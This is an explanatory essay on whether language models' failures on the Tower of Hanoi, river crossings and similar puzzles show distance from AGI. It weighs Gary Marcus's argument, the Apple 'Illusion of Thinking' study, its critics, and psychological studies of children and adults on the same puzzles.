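# What language models' failures on classic puzzles, compared with children and students, show about progress toward AGI

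## The argument from puzzles to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with roughly the breadth and adaptability of human thought. Researchers disagree about how close present systems are to it. One common test is to give a system a small puzzle with explicit rules and a checkable answer, then compare its performance with people's. Critics often conclude that a system must be far from AGI if it fails a puzzle that a child or a first-year student can solve. This conclusion depends on separate claims about people, machines, tests and AGI, and each needs its own evidence.

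A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by running it on examples. Developers train it to continue text by repeatedly adding a likely next word or part of a word. They usually train it further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to write out its working at length before it answers, largely through rewards for working that ends in a correct result. Two examples from early 2025 are OpenAI's o3-mini and the "thinking" version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

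### Marcus's argument of June 2025

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, made the best-known recent version of the argument in response to a study from Apple. The study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that the accuracy of reasoning models falls to nearly zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus observed that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve it with practice, and that first-semester AI students solve it routinely. He noted that Claude got less than 80% right with seven discs and almost nothing right with eight, and that o3-mini did no better. He concluded that the chances of models like these reaching AGI were "truly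 remote". The Guardian ran an adaptation with the phrase "puzzles a child can do" in its headline, which Marcus repeats in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

Marcus compressed all this into a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human learners, including children and beginning students, solve the puzzle.
2. Language models fail it.
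3. The failure shows that the models lack an ability. It does not come from an unsuitable test.
4. AGI needs that ability, and the present approach to building models will not supply it.

Therefore models of this kind are unlikely to reach AGI.

The conclusion would follow without the comparison to children or students. If models lack something that AGI needs, and more of the same training will not provide it, that training will not produce AGI. The comparison supports the first premise by making the puzzle look easy, since failure on an easy puzzle has fewer explanations besides a missing ability. We would learn much less about what a model lacks from its failure at something most adults also find impossible.

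Marcus supports the last premise with a claim he has defended since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training data and tend to break down on cases unlike them. An AGI would constantly face unfamiliar cases. He also argues that if a model cannot reliably solve something as basic as the Tower of Hanoi, there is little reason to trust it with military strategy or molecular biology.

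In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus doubts that language models "on their own" could achieve AGI, a conclusion narrower than some of the headlines. He leaves room for other kinds of neural network, especially ones that work with conventional symbolic programs.

### The puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi, which the French mathematician Édouard Lucas introduced in 1883, has three pegs and a number of discs of different sizes. The discs start stacked on one peg, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, moving one disc at a time, taking only the top disc from a peg, and never placing a disc on a smaller one.

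With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves. In the table, disc 1 is the smallest and disc 3 the largest, and each cell lists the discs on a peg from bottom to top.

| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1. Disc 1 from left to right | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2. Disc 2 from left to middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disc 1 from right to middle | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
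| 4. Disc 3 from left to right | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5. Disc 1 from middle to left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disc 2 from middle to right | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7. Disc 1 from left to right | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The largest disc, disc 3, moves on the fourth move. It can move only when nothing lies on top of it and its destination peg is empty, so the two smaller discs must both be on the middle peg by then. Moves 1 to 3 put them there, and moves 5 to 7 put them back on top of disc 3. Each of these three-move sequences is itself a two-disc Tower of Hanoi.

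The same reasoning gives the minimum for any number of discs. Write T(n) for the fewest moves that solve the puzzle with n discs. Before the largest disc first moves, the other n − 1 discs must all have reached the one remaining peg, which takes at least T(n − 1) moves. The largest disc then needs at least one move. After its last move the other n − 1 discs must come back on top of it, which takes at least T(n − 1) moves again. A player who follows exactly this plan wastes nothing, so

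T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1.

Adding 1 to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1). So T(n) + 1 starts at 2 for one disc and doubles with each extra disc, which makes it 2^n. The minimum number of moves is therefore 2^n − 1, which is 7 for three discs, 127 for seven, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The puzzle can also be solved with a rule simple enough to follow by hand. On every odd-numbered move, the solver shifts the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, as if the pegs stood in a circle. The right direction depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. Someone who knows this rule hardly has to plan, though they still have to keep track of the discs. Solving eight discs instead of seven takes 128 more moves but uses the same rule.

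Three other puzzles come up repeatedly in this debate.

In river-crossing puzzles, a group has to cross in a small boat without leaving a forbidden combination of people together. In the classic version, three missionaries and three cannibals share a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Shojaee and colleagues used actors and their agents, where no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too.

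In block stacking, also known as Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern. Only the top block of a stack may move, either onto another stack or onto an empty space.

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string changes and makes a similar change to another. For example, if abc becomes abd, what should ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet".

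### What counts as solving it

Marcus compares language models with children and students on the Tower of Hanoi, but the comparison involves different tasks. He does not say how many discs his seven-year-old moves by hand, and he advises newcomers to start with just a few. He credits students with the ability to write a program, and illustrates the point with a computer solving the seven-disc puzzle using an algorithm that he thinks any introductory student should be able to write. The models in the Apple study could not run a program and had to write out every move themselves, at least 255 of them with eight discs. Success at one of these tasks and failure at another do not yet show a difference in ability.

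Marcus acknowledged the objection that ordinary people have similar well-known limits, which he credited to an anonymous account on X. He conceded that many people, though not all, make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, a commentary on the Apple study, includes a remark by Tony Ginart that people do not solve the ten-disc version by hand either.

Marcus answered that we build computers precisely to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes, and that AGI should combine this reliability with human adaptability. He added that people fail mostly for lack of memory, which should not limit a machine with gigabytes of it. Reliability is a reasonable thing to want from a machine, but this reply makes the calculator, rather than the child, the standard of comparison. Conceding that people fail too probably also weakens the argument more than Marcus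 allows. If many adults fail at eight discs, then a system's failure at eight discs cannot by itself show that it lacks something every competent human thinker has. It shows that the system is less reliable than a conventional program, which is a different complaint and needs a different link to AGI.

Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the Apple study, thought the result was important for a different reason. In a message that Marcus published, he said that the models' process, judging by their written reasoning, "is not logical and intelligent". He pointed to an experiment in which giving the models the solution algorithm and asking them only to follow it did not help. He also said the team was not claiming that only models have limits. His argument does not depend on the comparison with a seven-year-old, because it is about how the models fail, and it would stand even if every human failed on puzzles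 of the same size.

The ability that language models supposedly lack could be an understanding of the puzzle, meaning a grasp of why the smaller discs must first go to the spare peg, or it could be the ability to carry out a known procedure for hundreds of steps without a slip. Marcus appeals to the first when he compares the test to a mathematics exam in which the teacher wants to see whether a student understands integration, and to the second when he says that language models cannot be trusted to run algorithms as problems grow. A student may understand the method well enough to explain it perfectly and still misplace a disc at move 90. AGI plausibly needs the understanding, but the claim that it also needs faultless execution over 255 moves, without notes or tools, is harder to accept without further argument.

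Some readers doubted that the failures meant much. Simon Willison wrote on his blog on 15 June 2025 that the study was a more thorough example of the trick questions that expose language models' failings, and that it had received far more attention than it deserved.

### Where the comparison comes from

Researchers were giving programs and people the same problems long before there were language models. Marcus wrote that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956, but that program proved theorems in logic. The program associated with the Tower of Hanoi is their General Problem Solver, usually dated to 1957. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and set smaller goals along the way. 1957 is a fair date for the program but a doubtful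 one for its solution of this puzzle, because Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958, and Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver*, a set of notes on the version published in 1959, mentions only logic problems. In his follow-up, Marcus used the safer "around 1957".

The General Problem Solver could solve the Tower of Hanoi and other small formal puzzles, but it failed on real-world problems because the number of possible steps grew too large. Solving the Tower of Hanoi was therefore never a sign that a machine was close to general intelligence. This is consistent with Marcus's argument, which treats solving the puzzle as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. It does mean that his argument gives failure more weight than success, and that a model that later passes the test would earn little credit from him.

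Simon and Newell also had a different purpose: they compared machines with people on hard problems to understand people, whereas Marcus uses an easy problem to judge machines. Under the plan they described in *Human Problem Solving*, a researcher first writes a program that solves problems people find difficult, leaving out anything people are known to be incapable of, such as very rapid arithmetic. The researcher then records in detail how people solve the same problems, compares their methods with the program's, and revises the program. For Simon and Newell, the program explained human thinking only to the extent that it reached its answers by the same processes.

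Marcus's own use of young learners goes back to an experiment he published in *Science* in 1999. By his account, it showed that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard neural networks of the time could not. In 2025 he again compared a network that fails with a young learner who succeeds, this time a seven-year-old. But he offers the seven-year-old as an illustration, without data, whereas the infants took part in an experiment.

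In between, Marcus applied similar reasoning to GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, restates his argument that GPT makes ridiculous mistakes no human would make, so it must lack the specific skill of modeling the world. The post's author doubted that people have this skill in any pure form. He saw human thought as a messy set of patterns that at best approximates a model of the world, and he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* makes a milder version of Marcus's inference, warning that skill at expert tasks does not put AI systems close to AGI while they still fail puzzles that people find easy.

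### Which evidence tests which premise

Puzzle tests of models alone can show whether models fail, and at what puzzle size. Psychologists' records of people attempting the same puzzles show whether children and students succeed, and with how many discs in the Tower of Hanoi. Experiments that give children and models identical items test both whether models fail and whether children succeed, and they avoid comparing a child's short game with a model's list of 255 moves.

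It is harder to tell whether a failure reveals a missing ability. Researchers can compare errors, since a solver who knows the rule but loses track should make mistakes in different places from one who never knew it. They can also change the test conditions by adding examples, practice, tools or room to work through the steps. If the failure then disappears, the original test conditions were at least partly responsible for it.

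Tracking puzzle scores over time tests the claim that the present approach will not supply what language models lack. The scores cannot show that AGI requires it, because that depends on what one means by AGI.

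## Puzzle tests of models without a human group

Marcus took his figures from the Apple study, so his claim that language models fail the Tower of Hanoi depends on that study's methods. In that study, Shojaee and colleagues tested only models, not children, students or other people, so their results can show where the models of early 2025 failed but not whether people would have done better. Critics soon argued that some of the failures came from the test itself, and two other groups repeated parts of the study later in 2025.

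### The Apple study

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they distrusted published mathematics tests, whose questions may be in a model's training data. A high score would then partly reflect memory. They saw a hint of this in the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while models did worse, as one would expect if the older questions were in the training data. Researchers can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a program can check every move. Puzzles only partly prevent models from relying on memory, though. In the revised version of the study, the researchers accept that the training data probably includes standard programs for solving these puzzles.

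The tests used four puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi had its usual rules. In the river crossings, the boat held two people when there were two or three pairs of actors and agents, and three people when there were more. In the block-stacking puzzles, the solver had to take apart two stacks and build a single stack in which blocks from the two originals alternated. Checker jumping started with a row of red checkers on the left, blue checkers on the right and one empty space between them, and the two colours had to change places. A checker could slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it could never move back. With n checkers of each colour, the shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 24 for four of each.

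Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a closely related model that answers without reasoning at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work either way. The Chinese company DeepSeek makes a reasoning model, R1, and a conventional one, V3. The researchers also measured the accuracy of o3-mini at two settings and of a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens in each attempt, including their working. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the researchers analysed only attempts that followed the requested format. A simulator played through each list of moves. Solutions could be longer than necessary, but a single wrong move failed the whole attempt, so an eight-disc attempt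 with its first error at move 250 scored the same as one with an error at move 2.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long working did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model, though the reasoning models could solve somewhat larger puzzles before this happened.

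The number of moves does not explain why the models failed at some puzzles sooner than others. Reasoning models solved the Tower of Hanoi more than half the time when it took about 100 moves. Yet they failed at river crossings with three pairs, which take 11 moves, and at checker jumping with four checkers of each colour. In block stacking, R1 succeeded in 44.1% of its attempts with four blocks. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had little chance to learn river crossings with more than two pairs because the web contains few of them. That seems doubtful for three pairs, because the puzzle is a retelling of the old problem of three jealous husbands and their wives, which also takes 11 crossings. Perhaps replacing the couples with actors and agents made the puzzle harder to recognise.

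The reasoning models wrote more working as a puzzle grew, until the puzzle neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then wrote less, even though plenty of the token budget remained. The drop was clearest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. The researchers call this a scaling limit, meaning the models fail to use extra computation just when a puzzle seems to require it.

The researchers also checked the solutions Claude tried in its working. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then carried on. In one example with two discs, it found the three-move solution and then restated it six times. On harder puzzles, correct solutions tended to appear late, after several wrong ones. From eight discs upward, the working contained almost no correct solutions.

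The models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. This surprised the researchers, because following a method should take far less computation than finding one.

Critics objected that the models probably already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so seeing it again didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with checker jumping, which they considered less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. But while the Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, the one for checker jumping tries possible moves in turn and backs up from dead ends, so a model following it still has to search for the solution. Failure with the checker jumping algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a model can't carry out prescribed steps.

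### Would ordinary slips produce a collapse?

A long list of moves offers many chances for a slip, so the accuracy of any imperfect solver will fall as a puzzle grows. A simple assumption gives an idea of how fast. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever happens on the other moves. It then completes m moves without an error with probability p^m. If it solves the seven-disc puzzle, which takes 127 moves, in 80% of attempts, then p^127 = 0.8. That makes p about 0.9982, or one slip in roughly 570 moves. With eight discs, the model should succeed with probability

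p^255 = 0.8^(255/127) ≈ 0.64.

It should therefore solve about 64% of eight-disc puzzles, 41% of nine-disc puzzles and 17% of ten-disc puzzles. Claude had roughly the same accuracy at seven discs but solved almost none of the eight-disc puzzles.

The small number of attempts doesn't explain the gap between the seven-disc and eight-disc results. If a model solves 20 of 25 seven-disc puzzles, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 59%. Even then, it should solve about 35% of eight-disc puzzles, and the chance of 25 failures in a row would be about 1 in 50,000.

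The position of the errors is also evidence against a constant error rate per move. The shortest eight-disc solution starts with a seven-disc one, so its first 127 moves should be about as hard as the seven-disc puzzle. Yet Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake with eight discs typically came between moves 40 and 50. Ten and twelve discs allow a closer comparison, because their shortest solutions share the first 1,023 moves exactly. Models sometimes got past move 100 with ten discs but made a mistake in the same sequence before move 50 with twelve.

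One possible reason is that the models reasoned less. *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model* quotes an observer who noticed that, with more than about seven discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped reasoning through individual moves. It stated the problem and the algorithm, then listed the moves directly. If skipping this reasoning made each move more error-prone, that would help to explain the collapse. This is an informal observation, and testing it properly would require controlling how much reasoning the model does.

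Another possible cause was the randomness with which models choose their tokens. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the token with the highest probability. When Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 at temperature zero, it collapsed at eight discs. With the usual randomness, it had solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. Randomness was therefore not the main cause, and it may have helped slightly. The 18.2% needs some caution, because 25 attempts would give a multiple of 4%. The number of attempts counted must have been different, perhaps because some did not follow the requested format.

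Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that slips are not independent. They tested three models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on eight repetitive tasks that included arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi. At each step, a model has to pick out a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest. In their account, it does this slightly inaccurately, the inaccuracies build up as the task gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Because many of the tokens are alike, the same inaccuracy affects them all, and the errors tend to reinforce one another.

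They found that the formula p^m fits the measured accuracies poorly, and proposed another:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here a is the accuracy and c is the length of the task. The noise rate r measures how inaccurate each step is, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. Together they give the probability that the sum of the squares of q random errors stays below the threshold.

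When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). On the Tower of Hanoi, a model with 80% accuracy over the 127 moves for seven discs would then have about 33% over the 255 moves for eight. If q were 4, its accuracy for eight discs would be about 17%. Errors that reinforce one another can therefore explain a much steeper fall than independent errors can, but with values like these they do not bring accuracy close to zero by eight discs.

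Raju and Netrapalli also ran a cleaner version of the experiment. They asked for the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle and labelled the discs in random order, so that a memorised list would be useless. They explained in the prompt how to find the disc to move at each step from the position of the last 1 in the move number written in binary. Move 4 is 100 in binary, with the last 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. Since the models didn't have to work out a method, Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to accumulated small errors rather than to a failure of reasoning.

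Shojaee and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion from a similar result. Both teams found that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure they were given. The teams disagree about whether that is a failure of reasoning, which depends on whether reasoning includes executing a known method without mistakes. Raju and Netrapalli kept the number of discs at ten, so their experiment can't explain why models did worse on the same moves when the puzzle was larger. Their formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

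### Did the models run out of room?

One of the first criticisms was that the models had too little room to write out their answers. The best-known version is Lawsen's (2025) comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, he later said that the comment was a joke full of errors and that he never meant it as a genuine rebuttal. But many readers took it seriously, and some of its points were correct.

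The models had to write each move of the Tower of Hanoi as three numbers in brackets, for the disc, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. That takes about 10 tokens, so a full list for n discs takes about 10(2^n − 1). If the model instead repeated the whole list so far after every move, it would write 10 tokens, then 20, then 30, and so on. The total for m moves would be

10(1 + 2 + … + m) = 5m(m + 1).

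| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens if the model repeats the list after every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 336 million |

A budget of 64,000 tokens is enough for a single list of moves for up to 12 discs, if the working before it is not too long. Repeated lists would exceed the budget at seven discs.

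The first version of Lawsen's comment assumed that the models wrote out the full list of moves at every step. Apple had prompted them to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution, and he read this as requiring the repetition. That put the limit at six or seven discs, almost exactly where the models collapsed, which made the criticism look convincing. Readers then pointed out that the models went straight to the final list. Apple's results also fit poorly with the assumption, because Claude solved most seven-disc puzzles, and repeating the list would have taken more than 81,000 tokens per attempt. Lawsen corrected his estimate to 12 or 13 discs and accepted that most models collapsed well before that.

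He kept his conclusion but now argued that the models cut their answers short even though they had room to continue. He cited an informal repetition of the experiment in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. He added that models could write a short program for the fifteen-disc puzzle, although he had run too few trials for firm statistics. An automatic marker would score an abbreviated answer as a failure, whether or not the model could have finished it.

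Shojaee and colleagues replied that the collapse begins at seven or eight discs, far below the token limit, and that the first wrong move comes after about 100 of the 1,023 moves with ten discs and within the first 50 of 255 with eight. These early errors are a good answer to Lawsen's revised explanation, because a list that a model had only cut short would contain no wrong moves. Abbreviation may still explain some failures on the largest puzzles. The researchers accepted part of the criticism by removing all Tower of Hanoi results above 12 discs.

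Su, Marques and colleagues reported a more direct check in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games* (October 2025). They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on puzzles of up to eight discs with a limit of 30,000 tokens, less than half of Apple's limit. Accuracy still collapsed even though no answer reached the limit, so a shortage of tokens can't explain the collapse for these models and puzzle sizes.

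Su and colleagues also connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 to a program that made one move at a time, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the discs themselves, but their performance collapsed with fewer discs than when they wrote out the whole solution. They often returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves. Su and colleagues conclude that what looks like reasoning is mostly the repetition of likely patterns. They tested only two models on one puzzle and ran each condition once, so the evidence for such a strong conclusion is limited.

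Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with three to ten discs. They asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last answer had reached, so no single answer had to be long. In ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble from four discs. In most of those attempts, they made legal moves but kept moving discs back and forth without reaching the goal.

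These results make output length an unlikely explanation for the trouble near eight discs, but they don't rule out small errors as the cause. The model still had to get every move right across all the requests, so one slip could ruin an attempt, just as in a single long answer.

They also bear on why models write out less reasoning when a puzzle gets too large. Gemini used fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it could not solve, even though each request was only for a few moves. A need to save space for a long answer would not explain this. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think that the model implicitly recognises a hopeless task and gives up. Token counts alone can't confirm that, since they only measure how much a model wrote.

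### Faults in the puzzles

Lawsen also found faults in two of the puzzles. The instructions for block stacking required the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any correct one. Finding a reasonably short solution is easy, but no fast general method is known for finding the shortest. A model that followed the instructions would therefore have attempted a much harder task than the one the researchers scored. The instruction printed in the revised Apple study does not require the shortest solution. The mismatch might explain some of the poor results in block stacking, but not the failures on the other puzzles.

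The fault in the river crossings was more serious. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible, and counted the failure to solve it against the models. A boat for two can take up to three pairs across, and a boat for three can take up to five. With a boat for four or more, any number of pairs can cross.

The revised study leaves these puzzles out. In their reply, the researchers explain that the best boat size becomes four from six pairs upward, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This understates the problem, since the puzzles have no solution. The rest of the reply is stronger. Most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution of 11 moves exists, so removing the impossible puzzles does not change where the failures begin. A list of 11 moves is also far too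 short for the token limit to matter.

Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake with three pairs came as early as move 4. They also print part of Claude's working on a puzzle with only two pairs. Claude rejected a legal position three times as a breach of the rules, then missed a real breach and called its answer correct. These mistakes look more like trouble applying the rule than losing track in a long procedure, though one chosen example can't show how common such mistakes were.

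Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only river crossings that have a solution. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, a version that can be solved with at most three pairs. If those trials included three pairs, Gemini succeeded where most of the models Apple tested had failed. The failure would then be a limit of particular 2025 models rather than of language models in general, even at that time.

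Gemini also reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. A model could therefore produce a long sequence without a mistake, but this puzzle needs little planning because the same two steps can be repeated. Two pairs cross together and one pair rows back, which takes everyone over in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent.

Gemini succeeded least often and used the most tokens on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, with the worst results at five pairs. These crossings take far fewer moves, but shuttling intact pairs no longer works because only one pair fits in the boat at a time.

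## What people do on the same puzzles

Psychologists were studying people on the Tower of Hanoi by the 1930s, and their results support part of Marcus's claim about how models compare with children and students. Many young children can solve the puzzle with two or three discs, and most young adults can solve it with five if they can see the discs. But nobody appears to have measured how many people can list all 255 moves for eight discs without a mistake, as the models had to.

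### Children with two or three discs

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the puzzle to children and described their attempts in *The Grasp of Consciousness* (1974). Most of the five- and six-year-olds could not move three discs to another peg, even by trial and error. They could move two, but only after trying to get round the rules. Piaget concluded that children of this age do not plan a solution.

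David Klahr and Mary Robinson (1981) found more ability in children of the same age by changing the materials. They used three upturned cans that fitted over one another, which made the size rule obvious, and told a story about monkeys jumping between trees. The children saw the starting arrangement and the goal, and had to describe every move without moving the cans. Almost half of the four-year-olds could do this for three-move problems. Nearly all of the six-year-olds reliably gave perfect four-move solutions, and more than half gave perfect six-move solutions. Describing the moves is closer to the models' task than moving discs by hand, although the children's plans were far shorter.

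In 1979, Byrnes and Spitz tested children and adolescents of every age from 6 to 18, and a group of college students. To pass, they had to solve the puzzle twice in a row in the fewest possible moves. By age eight, nearly all could do this with two discs. With three discs, performance improved between the ages of 7 and 9 and again between 11 and 14, so a good many ten-year-olds must still have been failing. The most common error was in the first move, which requires looking furthest ahead because the right peg for the smallest disc depends on where the largest one has to go.

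A seven-year-old is therefore only beginning the first improvement, on a puzzle that takes seven moves. These results do not contradict Marcus, because Byrnes and Spitz used a strict test that a child who reached the goal in nine moves would fail, and Marcus was describing a bright, patient child who had practised. Few researchers have followed ordinary children through repeated practice on the puzzle. Still, the evidence supports his example only for a small tower, and eight discs take about 36 times as many moves as three.

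### Adults with four discs or more

The most useful figures for adults come from Fansher, Shah and Hélie, in *The Effect of Mode of Presentation on Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving*. They analysed results from 129 students at Purdue University and then from 371 young adults recruited online. None had encountered the puzzle before. Each had 15 minutes to solve it with four discs and another 15 with five.

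Some people saw the discs move on a screen, while others saw only a still picture and had to keep track of the discs in their heads. The table gives the share who finished in time.

| Group and puzzle | Could see the discs move | Tracked the discs mentally |
|---|---|---|
| Students, four discs | 100% | 91% |
| Online group, four discs | 96% | 88% |
| Students, five discs | 93% | 63% |
| Online group, five discs | 87% | 55% |

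With five discs, hiding the current position lowered each group's success rate by about 30 percentage points. People who had to track the discs mentally could still ask to see the position, which the students typically did once and the online group did 13 to 16 times on average. If they tried an illegal move, they learned at once and could choose another. In the Apple study, a single illegal move failed the whole attempt. Fansher and colleagues do not report how many people would have passed under that rule.

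The time limit also affected the results. On the five-disc puzzle, people in the online group who tracked the discs mentally spent about 14 seconds on each move. At that pace, they could make about 64 moves in 15 minutes, roughly twice the minimum of 31. Most of those who ran out of time had made about the minimum number of moves or fewer, so many of them may have been slow rather than unable to solve the puzzle. At the same pace, listing the 255 moves needed for eight discs would take about an hour.

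People rarely found the shortest solution. In the online group, those who finished the four-disc puzzle took about twice the minimum number of moves on average. Among those who finished the five-disc puzzle, people who tracked the discs mentally took fewer moves than people who could see them. Fansher and colleagues suggest that a visible puzzle encourages quick trial and error because a bad move does little harm.

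In *Effects of Verbalization, Tempo, and Problem Size on Problem Solving*, Hallgren (1976) gave 84 psychology students a physical puzzle with five or six discs, told them to use as few moves as possible, and corrected any illegal moves. With five discs they made about 55 moves on average, 24 more than necessary. With six they made about 158, or 95 more than necessary. Adding one disc roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, but it nearly tripled the number of moves the students made.

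The instructions Hallgren gave his students made a large difference to how well they did, even with the same discs and rules. Students who had to give a reason for every move made far fewer unnecessary moves than those who worked in silence. Hallgren thought that having to give reasons led them to break the puzzle into parts. Some students returned to a position for at least the third time and repeated the same sequence of moves. This happened only with six discs, and mostly among students asked to think aloud, who made about seven such moves each.

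In at least one study, the Japanese *Learning by Doing再訪* ("Learning by Doing Revisited"), people solved the five-disc puzzle four times and then tried eight discs. Those who had thought aloud during the practice were more likely to apply the puzzle's recursive structure flexibly. This suggests that people can carry over what they learn from five discs to eight, which is some support for Marcus. But the study's published summary gives no success rate, so it does not show how many could complete 255 moves without an error.

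### What each strategy demands of memory

People can solve the Tower of Hanoi in several ways, some of which need much more memory than others. Goldwater's *Models of Problem Solving* (2010) classifies the strategies Herbert Simon analysed in 1975 as breaking the puzzle into smaller towers, two simpler methods based on how the pegs currently look, and learning the moves by rote.

The recursive strategy uses a chain of goals. Suppose the solver wants to move five discs from the left peg to the right. Disc 5 can move only when discs 1 to 4 are on the middle peg. To get disc 4 there, the solver must first put discs 1 to 3 on the right peg. That requires discs 1 and 2 on the middle peg, which in turn requires disc 1 on the right peg. The solver can now make the first move, but must remember where each of the four larger discs should go, or each of the seven larger discs in an eight-disc puzzle.

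A solver who can see the discs doesn't need to remember this chain. They can look for the largest disc not yet in place, see what blocks it, work out where the largest blocking disc must go, and continue until they find a move they can make. After making it, they can forget all of this and look again, because the discs' positions on the pegs provide the information that they would have to remember with the recursive strategy.

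The table compares these two strategies with rote learning and with the rule of moving the smallest disc on every odd-numbered move.

| Strategy | What the solver remembers between moves | Does the solver need to see the discs? | Does it work for any number of discs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive goals | A chain of unfinished goals and the position of the discs | No, but it helps | Yes |
| Perceptual rules | Only the rules and the final goal | Yes | Yes |
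| Alternating pattern | Whether the move is odd or even, and which way the smallest disc travels | Only to find the other legal move | Yes |
| Rote learning | The whole list of moves and the current place in it | No | No |

A correct solution doesn't show which strategy the solver used. A child who moves three discs correctly in the Tower of Hanoi may understand why the two smaller ones must go to the spare peg, or may have memorised the seven moves. A solver who fails without visible discs may have failed only because they relied on seeing them.

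Practice can also change a person's strategy. Goldwater describes a study by Anzai and Simon (1979) of one person who attempted the five-disc Tower of Hanoi four times. At first she mainly avoided undoing her last move or moving the same disc twice in a row. By her third attempt she was setting recursive goals for individual discs, and by her fourth she was thinking in terms of whole towers. She also came to treat moving the top three discs as a single step. A test that stopped after her first attempt would have missed the ability she developed over the next three.

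Psychologists often use the puzzle to measure executive function, their term for a person's ability to keep working towards a future goal. Researchers think the puzzle involves abilities such as planning, working memory and self-restraint (Welsh and Huizinga, 2005). A person who lacks any of these can do badly even if they understand the rules.

### The same puzzle in different words

How hard people find a puzzle also depends on how the experimenter describes it. In one retelling of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes and must pass them around until each monster has the globe that matches its size. In another, the monsters keep their globes but change the globes' sizes. Every position and move in these stories corresponds to one in the original puzzle.

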